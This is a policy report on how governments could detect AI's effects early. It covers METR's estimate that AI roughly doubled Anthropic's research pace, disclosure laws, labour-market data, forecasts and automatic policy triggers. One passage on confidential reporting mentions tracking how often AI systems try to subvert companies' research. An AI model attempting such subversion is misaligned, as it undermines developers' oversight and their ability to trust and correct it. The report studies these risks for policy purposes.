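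For the November assessment of Anthropic, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, they found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

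Outsiders could not have seen most of this themselves. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, and that a sustained acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. This is a good argument for Cotra's quarterly scores. METR published its estimate about 13 months after the faster growth began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a few months of fast progress could be chance. But OpenAI also kept its pretraining-loss record private until nine months after the acceleration it shows, and Kaplan did not publish Anthropic's until December.

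Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

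The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's evidence that it already had. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether the true figure is just under or just over two. But the evidence does make it likely that progress has sped up considerably, which is more useful for a government to know.

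### What the law makes companies disclose

Current law requires companies to disclose little of this information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about AI's role in AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Some transparency laws are in force, but they do not focus on AI's role in this research.

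California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires safety policies, incident reports (generally due within 15 days), and a published report with each new advanced model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, the largest developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. But SB 53 lets companies decide what to measure. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on transparency.

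Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than a set amount of computing power. They must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents. None of these rules requires developers to report quarterly benchmark scores, the share of research that AI leads, or the results of productivity trials. Bodkin and colleagues add that rules that apply only when a company releases a model miss the risks from models it uses internally.

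People who want more disclosure disagree about who should receive it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some measures, such as how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert the companies' research. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep such details private. Rivals could copy a method that was working unusually well, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster progress is itself dangerous, publishing everything could increase the danger. Wiblin, who once worked at Australia's Productivity Commission, points out that the commission could demand almost any company document, though he never saw it use the power. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, makes a similar comparison with central banks, which can collect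 confidential information from firms to assess risks to the whole financial system.

Cotra thinks confidential reporting is better than nothing but much less useful than publication. Researchers are still working out which measures matter, and an agency with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret them quickly or confidently enough. It would also have to persuade everyone else to act on evidence they could not see. She compares the task to raising the alarm about COVID-19, which took a society-wide debate. If the data were public, a well-known sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan could change many minds by examining it and concluding that the danger was real.

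Publishing an industry average instead of each company's figures would hide little, because there are so few leading companies. If three companies reported, each could subtract its own figure and work out the average of its two rivals.

Benchmark scores and the share of research that AI leads could be public, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already published such figures without apparent harm to themselves. The law would still need to require publication, because a company can stop volunteering a figure once it becomes embarrassing. Details of training methods, and of what limits their progress, would be better reported privately to an agency with technical staff and the power to demand them.

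METR's work at Anthropic was a version of this arrangement, in which outsiders saw the evidence and the public received the conclusions. But it depended on Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic decided what METR had to leave out. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Congressional committees can already demand documents without a new law.

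## Can faster data, forecasts or market prices give earlier warning?

Several sources other than model tests and company disclosures might reveal AI's effects before official statistics do. Payroll firms and job sites record hiring as it happens. AI companies know what customers use their models for, and pollsters can ask people what has changed at work. Forecasters and investors can respond to effects that have not happened yet. But each source either covers only part of the economy or has a short or mixed record, so a government that relies on them gets earlier warnings along with more false alarms.

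### Payroll records and job advertisements

Payroll records are the most reliable fast data because they show who was paid. ADP's records arrive monthly and include workers' ages and occupations, while the nearly complete official count takes about five months and doesn't include occupations.

The American payroll study of young workers could have come out much earlier than August 2025. By June 2026, employment growth in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 18 percentage points behind growth in the least exposed, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the gap had grown steadily since ChatGPT's release and the margin of error had been constant, a monthly check would have found a statistically significant gap around April 2024, 16 months before the study came out.

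In 2024, though, nobody knew which comparison to check. Suppose an analyst tracks 20 unrelated groups of workers and treats any result with a 5% probability of arising by chance as a signal. The probability of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and checking every month raises it further. The gap was also much larger in ADP's data than in the Census Bureau's survey, so a government could misjudge the size of even a real effect.

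Job advertisements change sooner than payrolls. If an insurer stops replacing junior claims handlers and 3% of them leave each month, their number takes three to four months to fall by 10%, but the advertisements for those jobs disappear in the first month. Companies that collect advertisements from the web can publish figures weekly or monthly, by occupation and seniority.

But the number of job advertisements changes with anything that affects hiring, including interest rates and bad storms. Advertisements also miss jobs that firms fill through personal contacts, and some stay online after the firm has stopped recruiting. A government that responded to every swing like the recent one in Revelio Labs' tracker would act on many false alarms.

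### Records of AI use

AI companies hold the best records of what people use AI for. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published some of its records in the Anthropic Economic Index, with a new edition every few months. The index matches a sample of conversations with Claude to the tasks in the O*NET database of occupations. It also separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work through it with the model. A shift towards handing over tasks could show that claims handlers' work was changing even while their job titles and pay stayed the same. Official statistics would miss that change.

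The main weakness of an AI company's usage data is that they cover only its own models. Suppose insurers send 10,000 requests a week to AI models, and Claude's share rises from 20% to 40% because a rival has raised its prices. Anthropic's records would show insurers' use doubling from 2,000 requests to 4,000, even though their total use had not changed. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) likewise says that any single platform has "only a partial picture".

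The companies also choose what to publish. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) argue that AI providers gain more from the belief that AI at work is inevitable than from transparency. They want the law to give researchers access to usage data, so that researchers can check what firms and workers say about their own use of AI.

The index's track record is short but encouraging. In the payroll study, young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude. But that comparison was made after the decline had happened, and nobody has yet used the index to correctly predict which occupation would see such a decline next.

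### Asking the public

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Pulse surveys people in many countries every two months. Jackson's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes three groups of questions, about how AI is spreading, how much people trust it, and whether they expect it to make life better or worse. Some questions, such as whether an employer expects staff to use AI or lets them choose, would be hard to answer from any administrative record. Respondents also report whether they know anyone who has lost a job to automation.

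That last question can pick up a harm while it is still rare. Suppose AI has displaced one worker in a thousand, and each respondent knows 150 workers. A survey of 1,000 workers would reach about one displaced person directly, but roughly 140 respondents would know one if displaced workers were spread evenly. But respondents also have to know why their acquaintance lost the job. If one in ten respondents wrongly blames automation for an ordinary layoff, the survey would collect about 100 mistaken reports, compared with roughly 140 correct ones.

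Opinions are even weaker evidence. Goodger and Wierzbicka cite a finding that 41% of European workers who use AI worry it will displace them, but national employment data show little displacement. Those workers may be right about the future, but their answers don't measure displacement that has already happened.

Jackson makes a different claim, that the survey gives early warning of political tension. Even respondents who thought they would probably lose their jobs expected the cost of living and their free time to improve over the next decade. If prices rise or jobs disappear instead, disappointed people could demand new restrictions on AI. The claim is plausible, and official unemployment figures would not reveal this tension, but the survey has no track record yet of predicting it.

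### What Brussels and London plan to watch

In June 2026 two research and advocacy organisations, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, brought economists, civil servants and civil society groups together in Brussels to rank the indicators the EU should track. Goodger and Wierzbicka report four priorities: junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure caused by AI, and the labour share. The table lists exposure and adoption separately because they measure different stages.

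| Indicator | Leads or lags job losses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Junior vacancies | Leads by months | Firms cancel advertisements before headcount falls |
| AI exposure | Leads by an unknown time | It rates what AI could do, not what firms do with it |
| AI adoption | Usually leads | Firms often adopt AI before they cut hiring |
| Firm structure | Moves at about the same time | A team with fewer juniors is itself the effect |
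| Labour share | Lags | Many small changes in jobs, pay and profits have to add up |

The labour share belongs on the participants' list because they were choosing what matters for understanding the labour market, but only vacancies and adoption look useful for early warning. Participants also warned that the sources differ greatly in reliability, and that analysts often treat exposure as if it measured the risk of losing a job. Goodger and Wierzbicka want a permanent EU unit that publishes live dashboards instead of occasional reports.

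Britain has already set up something of this kind, the AI Economics Institute, which launched in June 2026. It belongs jointly to the Treasury and the science and technology ministry, and its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI. The institute also inherits an arrangement for using LinkedIn's data on skills and jobs. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised in a joint statement to share "insights" about AI use, which is a weaker commitment than sharing their records.

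The institute will collect regular indicators, build dashboards for use across government, and develop scenarios for the economy, according to the UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026). It does not make policy. It will publish "selected analysis", so outsiders may not see everything that ministers see. The launch documents contain plans but no findings.

Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. In November an MP asked how the government was monitoring AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), mentions another £23 million for the institute and several training schemes, but gives no figure for either kind of job. Linking company data to Britain's monthly payroll tax records is probably the institute's best chance of giving earlier warning. The institute plans to explore with the tax authority what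 data researchers could use.

### Forecasts as an indicator

A forecast can change before anything in the economy does. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most systematic attempt to turn expert opinion on AI into a regular series. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Members of the public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, answer the same questions. The surveys are meant to be monthly, but the eighth ended in May 2026, about 11 months after the launch.

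Panellists give written reasons for their forecasts, which for most quantities include a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and gave a 25% chance that the share would stay below 9%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by then, up from 6%. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

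The question on working hours is the closest to the labour market, and its first result is in. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction site, gives the experts' forecasts as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. The actual figure for 2025 was 5.7%. The experts' forecast was too low because the institute had shown them a starting figure of 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to about 4.1%. The experts also overestimated growth, since they expected the share to double and it grew by about 40%. Governments that use forecasts therefore still need good statistics.

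The panel has underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was under way, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

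The largest error was in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Many of the panellists who gave low odds pointed out that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, so only part of the error came from underestimating AI's mathematical ability. But Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median forecast for this kind of achievement was about 2054.

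Todd, a LEAP panellist, had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that others were too cautious. But an earlier tournament also suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

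Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still no better than the rule. This weakens the case for using forecasters as an early warning, because a government can extend a trend without them. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a rule. The rule would do worse at a turning point, when a government most needs help, but the tournament does not show that forecasters do any better then.

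Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create the scenario, first put progress at about 65% of its pace and later at about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 32. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that earlier forecasts on the site Metaculus also tended to predict progress too soon. The recent tendency to underestimate AI may therefore not last.

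Forecasters predict AI's effects on society less accurately than its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecasts for the year's benchmark scores were mostly close. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch suggests that these forecasts were worse partly because data on real-world effects is poor.

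Scaling up every forecast to correct for the recent bias would have been a mistake for employment, since Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' disagreement about the economy is mainly over what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less over how soon such AI will arrive. Better forecasts of capability would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

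Most forecasts of the labour market are too new to check for accuracy. Metaculus launched a hub for them in 2026, with questions for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expect unemployment among graduates of four-year colleges to double from 6% to 12% by 2035. If the forecasters are right, colleges have years to change their courses, but they would have to start long before anyone could check the forecast.

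AI systems now make forecasts too, which removes most of the cost and delay of asking people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems in a Metaculus contest, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute has built a dashboard on which AI models update their estimates of catastrophic risks almost continuously. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers don't yet know how well AI does on less ordinary questions, especially conditional ones. A labour ministry would mostly want conditional forecasts, such as how many claims handlers would lose their jobs if insurers were free to automate every small claim.

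Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check, whoever makes them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Even if the true chance were ten times as high, there would be a 97% chance of no such catastrophe by then.

### Interest rates and share prices

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so the prices they set might be better evidence than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy, whether for good or ill. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save today and may want to borrow, and people who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to save. Either way, fewer people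 are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

A standard formula in economics captures both effects:

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures people's impatience, and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no chance of catastrophe, r is 3%. If everyone became certain that growth would be 20% a year, r would be 21%.

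When the argument first appeared in January 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

Long-term rates respond little when investors are unsure whether a transformation will come. With the same figures and theory, if investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 20% a year for the next 30 years and a 90% chance that it will stay at 2%, the 30-year rate rises by only about 0.35 percentage points. An extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to investors in the boom, so they price the bond almost entirely on its value if growth stays ordinary. A 10% chance of catastrophe within the 30 years also adds about 0.35 points, and even a 50% chance of the boom adds only 2.3 points. A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident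 of a transformation, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

Another objection is that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what the growth consists of. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mostly gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less, so they would have less reason to save. But if it brought things that money cannot buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates need not rise. Critics also doubt that people who feared a catastrophe would stop saving, since savings are useful in any future where they survive.

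Real interest rates have risen since the argument appeared. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds went from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. If AI explained the whole increase, the figures above would imply that investors saw about a one in four chance of a 30-year boom. But bond yields alone can't show how much of the increase came from AI, because central banks were fighting inflation and the US government was borrowing heavily, and either could explain the rise without AI.

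Share prices moved far more. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, was worth less than $400 billion at the start of 2023 and $5 trillion in October 2025. Investors evidently expected enormous chip sales, and Nvidia's share price reflected this well before most firms had adopted AI. But the price is nearly useless to a labour ministry, because Nvidia would profit whether its chips replaced claims handlers or helped them. The stock market as a whole is also an imperfect measure of expected growth, because faster growth can raise both future profits and interest rates, and higher rates make those profits worth less today.

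### How many months each source could add

The gains below are rough estimates of how much earlier each source could give warning than official employment data. The gain from payroll records is four months, because they take one month and the official count takes five. The gain from job advertisements is the three to four months over which headcount drifts down after a hiring freeze, plus up to two months from faster publication. The estimate for AI use comes from the Danish central bank's study, in which firms that adopted AI employed 6% fewer people after two years than their earlier trend implied.

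| Source | Possible gain | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | About 4 months | Moderate, and high if analysts compare many groups |
| Job advertisements | 3 to 6 months | High, because they follow the business cycle |
| Records of AI use | 12 to 24 months | High, because heavy use often leaves jobs unchanged |
| Public surveys | 0 to 3 months | High for job losses, unknown for political tension |
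| Expert forecasts | A year or more for capabilities, unproven for jobs | Recently low for capabilities, unknown for jobs |
| Interest rates and share prices | None that a government could rely on | Very high |

These gains overlap, so a government cannot add them together. In the invented example where a response takes 30 months, the warning comes 7 months too late if job losses double every 7 months. Job advertisements could close most of that gap. If losses double every 4 months, the warning comes 17 months too late, and only records of AI use or forecasts might give enough notice. Neither can yet show how many jobs would be lost or who would lose them.

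Using two sources together reduces false alarms only if they go wrong for different reasons. A recession would cut both job advertisements and payrolls, so a fall in both is little better as evidence of AI's effects than a fall in one. But a recession would not by itself make insurers hand more of their claims to AI agents. If junior vacancies fell fastest in the occupations where people were handing the most work to AI, that would be better evidence than either change alone, though policymakers would have to wait for the slower of the two sources.

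## Can a law be written to act when an indicator crosses a line?

A legislature can decide in advance what will happen if an indicator reaches a certain level. For example, a law might extend unemployment benefits by 13 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 6.5%. That level is called a trigger, and the extension starts without a new bill. Economists call policies that automatically expand and shrink with the economy automatic stabilisers.

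Legislators still have to debate the policy, but they do so before the harm begins, so the decision delay, D, falls to almost nothing. The timing condition T > O + D + I becomes T > O + I. In the invented example of displaced claims handlers, help arrived 3 months late. A trigger would remove the 10 months spent on the decision, so help would arrive with 7 months to spare. If the harm became hard to undo after 20 months instead of 30, help would still be 3 months late unless the government had built its payment system beforehand.

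The observation delay remains, and a trigger can lengthen it. In March 2020 senators voted for Covid relief before the unemployment figures came out, because they could see businesses closing. A trigger can't take effect until the official figure is published, and it usually depends on an average of several months.

### Extended Benefits

The United States has had a trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in the state is high. Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) lists the conditions, any one of which is enough:

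| Measure | Level | Compared with the same period in the previous two years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate (all states) | 5% | At least 120% of the two-year average | 13 |
| Insured unemployment rate (optional) | 6% | No comparison | 13 |
| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 6.5% | At least 110% of either year | 13 |
| Total unemployment rate (optional) | 8% | At least 110% of either year | 20 |

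The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. The total unemployment rate comes from the household survey and is averaged over three months. Averaging causes little delay in a sudden crisis. If the weekly insured rate jumps from 1% to 20%, the 13-week average passes 5% in the third week, but if it jumps from 2% to 6%, the average doesn't pass 5% until the tenth.

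In 2020 the programme started quickly. The Labor Department announced on 3 May that Minnesota had qualified, and every state except South Dakota qualified that year, according to Bell, Hedin and colleagues in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. This was early enough, because hardly anyone laid off that spring needed the extra weeks of benefits yet. A worker who lost a job in mid-March had regular benefits until mid-September, then 13 more weeks under a temporary programme that Congress had just created.

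Those 39 weeks ran out in mid-December. On 13 December the Labor Department announced that Extended Benefits in Minnesota would end after the 19th. The state's insured rate had fallen to 4.80%, but only because the official measure leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension. Bell and colleagues calculate that with those people included, the rate would have been 7.41% and rising. About 25,000 people in Minnesota were receiving Extended Benefits in the final week. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving the payments. Congress soon lengthened the temporary programme, and many of them could move to that.

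Congress introduced this flaw in 1980, when it stopped counting people on Extended Benefits. The comparison with earlier years is another weakness, and it could matter more for AI. If AI pushed a state's insured unemployment rate up to 6% and kept it there, two years later the rate would be 100% of its earlier level, below the required 120%. A state without any of the optional conditions would then stop paying, although unemployment had not improved. Payments also stop for everyone at once, however many weeks a person has left.

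States have been reluctant to adopt the more responsive conditions, probably because they normally pay half the cost. Only ten used the total unemployment rate before the pandemic. When the federal government temporarily paid the full cost, 13 states adopted that measure but wrote their laws so that it would lapse when the federal money ended. The programme has paid nothing for any period of unemployment since April 2022.

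The automatic trigger for extended unemployment benefits has not replaced emergency legislation. Congress has created temporary benefit programmes nine times since the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Lapses in those programmes show why a trigger is worth having. The programme for the 2008 recession lapsed five times while Congress argued over renewing it. When the pandemic programmes lapsed in December 2020, Congress renewed them within days, but about 185,000 Californians could not claim again until March because the state had to update its computer systems.

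### The Sahm rule

Extended Benefits reach people who have been out of work for months. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, wanted a trigger that would start payments near the beginning of a recession, when extra spending could still limit the damage. She proposed in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) that the government automatically send money to households once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

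Applied to past data, the Sahm rule gives a signal in the early months of every US recession since 1970 and at no other time. Official confirmation of a recession comes much later. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

The Sahm rule signalled a recession again in July 2024. Unemployment had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above the previous year's low of 3.6%. No recession followed. Part of the rise came from people, including recent immigrants, joining the labour force faster than employers hired them. Sahm warned at the time that the rule might be overstating the weakness.

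The cost of such a false alarm depends on the policy it triggers. Sahm proposed payments worth about 0.7% of GDP in the first year, which would have been roughly $200 billion in 2024. Senator Bennet (2025) describes a bill with the same 0.5-point test but a cheaper response, 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits. If the bill had been law in 2024, only people who had used up their regular benefits would have received anything.

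The Sahm rule would also detect slow job losses from AI better than the three-month test discussed earlier, because it allows a year for the rise to build. In the invented example, losses become hard to manage at 5% of jobs. Assuming again that nothing else moves the unemployment rate, the rule would give about 36 months of warning if losses doubled every 24 months, 19 months if they doubled every 7, and 11 months if they doubled every 4. If there were no delay in deciding to act, a programme that took 14 months to implement would be in time in the first two cases. In the third, only a payment through an existing system would be in time.

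### Proposals to tie worker support to data

In October 2026 four Democratic senators, led by Ron Wyden, released a bill that would repair several of the faults in Extended Benefits. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) includes better triggers, full federal funding, and a transition for people with weeks left when their state no longer qualifies. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. But states would have until January 2028, more than 14 months after the bill's release, to make many of the changes to regular benefits. If Congress adopts a trigger after displacement has begun, the ordinary delays still apply once, while the law is passed and put into effect.

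*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tie a tax on large AI companies to the unemployment rate. While unemployment was 5% or lower, companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. The rates would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. An ordinary recession would also raise the rates, so companies could pay more because of job losses they had not caused.

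Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes triggers that expand support "when layoffs spike". That would work for a wave of layoffs, but the evidence so far is that firms using AI hire fewer people without laying more off, so a layoff trigger would have missed almost all of the drop in hiring.

Liu's proposal is designed to respond to changes that occur before anyone loses a job. Large users of robots would report what their machines do, and a defined change would trigger advance notice to workers, retraining partly paid for by the firm, or a faster competition review. Automatic adjustment funds, financed by employers or by a charge linked to deployment, would pay for wage insurance and aid to affected regions. In Liu's example of a warehouse operator, a review begins if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%.

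Liu offers these figures only as an illustration, and they show how hard it is to choose good ones. A trial that grew from 10 robot hours a week to 13 would meet the first condition, and a poor year for orders could meet the second. Requiring a minimum number of robot hours would exclude the trial, and comparing hours worked per order would help account for a fall in demand.

*Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay by Skladany in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, applies the idea to almost everything AI might affect. Lawmakers would pass several sets of rules now, and events would determine which took effect. Mounting job losses might trigger extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage, while job growth might trigger better sick leave and lower corporate subsidies. Some measures would use a sliding scale instead of a single threshold. For example,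 taxes on the wealthy would rise with inequality.

Skladany argues that such a law would make politicians think through several futures and let companies know in advance which rules they would face. But he points out that legislators could change the rules later, which makes them less predictable. Congress would also have to agree on what happens whether or not the indicator crosses the line. That could be easier than agreeing on a forecast, since a member who expects no job losses can vote for a programme that he thinks will never start. It will not be easy if members disagree about whether a universal wage is a good policy at all.

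### Triggers for AI models

Some triggers depend on what an AI model can do, so they can take effect before any harm occurs. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) describes pledges by AI companies of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure ordinary users could not get that help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made such commitments.

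At least one of these commitments has had an effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons, though it had not established that it had. Requiring action whenever a crossing can't be ruled out puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry on as before. This shortens the observation delay but causes more false alarms.

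Skladany considers the commitments insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and let each company decide privately what is safe enough. A company can also rewrite its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

The EU's AI Act contains a binding trigger. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and applies its stricter duties for the most capable models. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, so the indicator is available with almost no delay. A developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can also designate smaller models that are dangerous.

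Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose biggest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 18 months, whether or not models of that size were still unusual. Conversely, better training methods let a model below the threshold do what once required a model above it. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

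### A trigger for junior hiring, put to the test

Suppose Congress wanted a trigger for the best-documented effect of AI on jobs, weaker hiring of young people. Each month the Labor Department would compare employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with their employment in the least exposed fifth. If employment in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, had dropped 10 points from its three-year high, anyone under 30 who had looked for work for six months could claim a paid training place. The department would stop offering new places once that drop had stayed below 8 points for six months, and people already in training would finish their courses.

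**Choice of measure.** The law would have to specify either ADP's payroll records or the Census Bureau's survey, and that choice would have determined whether anyone got a training place. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap widened by 13 points in the ADP records and by 2 in the survey. The law would also have to specify a rating of exposure to AI, and the Australian results depended on which rating researchers used. *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (Roll Call, 2026) cites experts who say the biggest change may be in people's tasks rather than in unemployment. If they are right, no employment figure would help.

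**Attribution.** Adjusting for education cuts the gap in ADP's data to 9 points, just below the trigger, and economists could argue for years over whether to make that adjustment. The sketch makes that dispute matter less by offering training to any young jobseeker, whatever the cause of their difficulty. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends strengthening support for people who lose a job "for any reason".

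The alternative is to require each worker to show what caused their job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, workers had to petition the government, and officials had to find that trade had contributed to the layoffs. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), Wyden's bill includes "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by AI. Officials would need some way of deciding who qualified.

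The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* implies that even the sketch is too narrow. It warns that policymakers might help early-career workers and then find that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble, and it recommends making sure that ordinary unemployment insurance can handle any kind of shock. This is a good objection, but ordinary insurance does little for school-leavers, who have no earnings record to claim on. The jobseeker's allowance in Wyden's bill is meant to fill such gaps.

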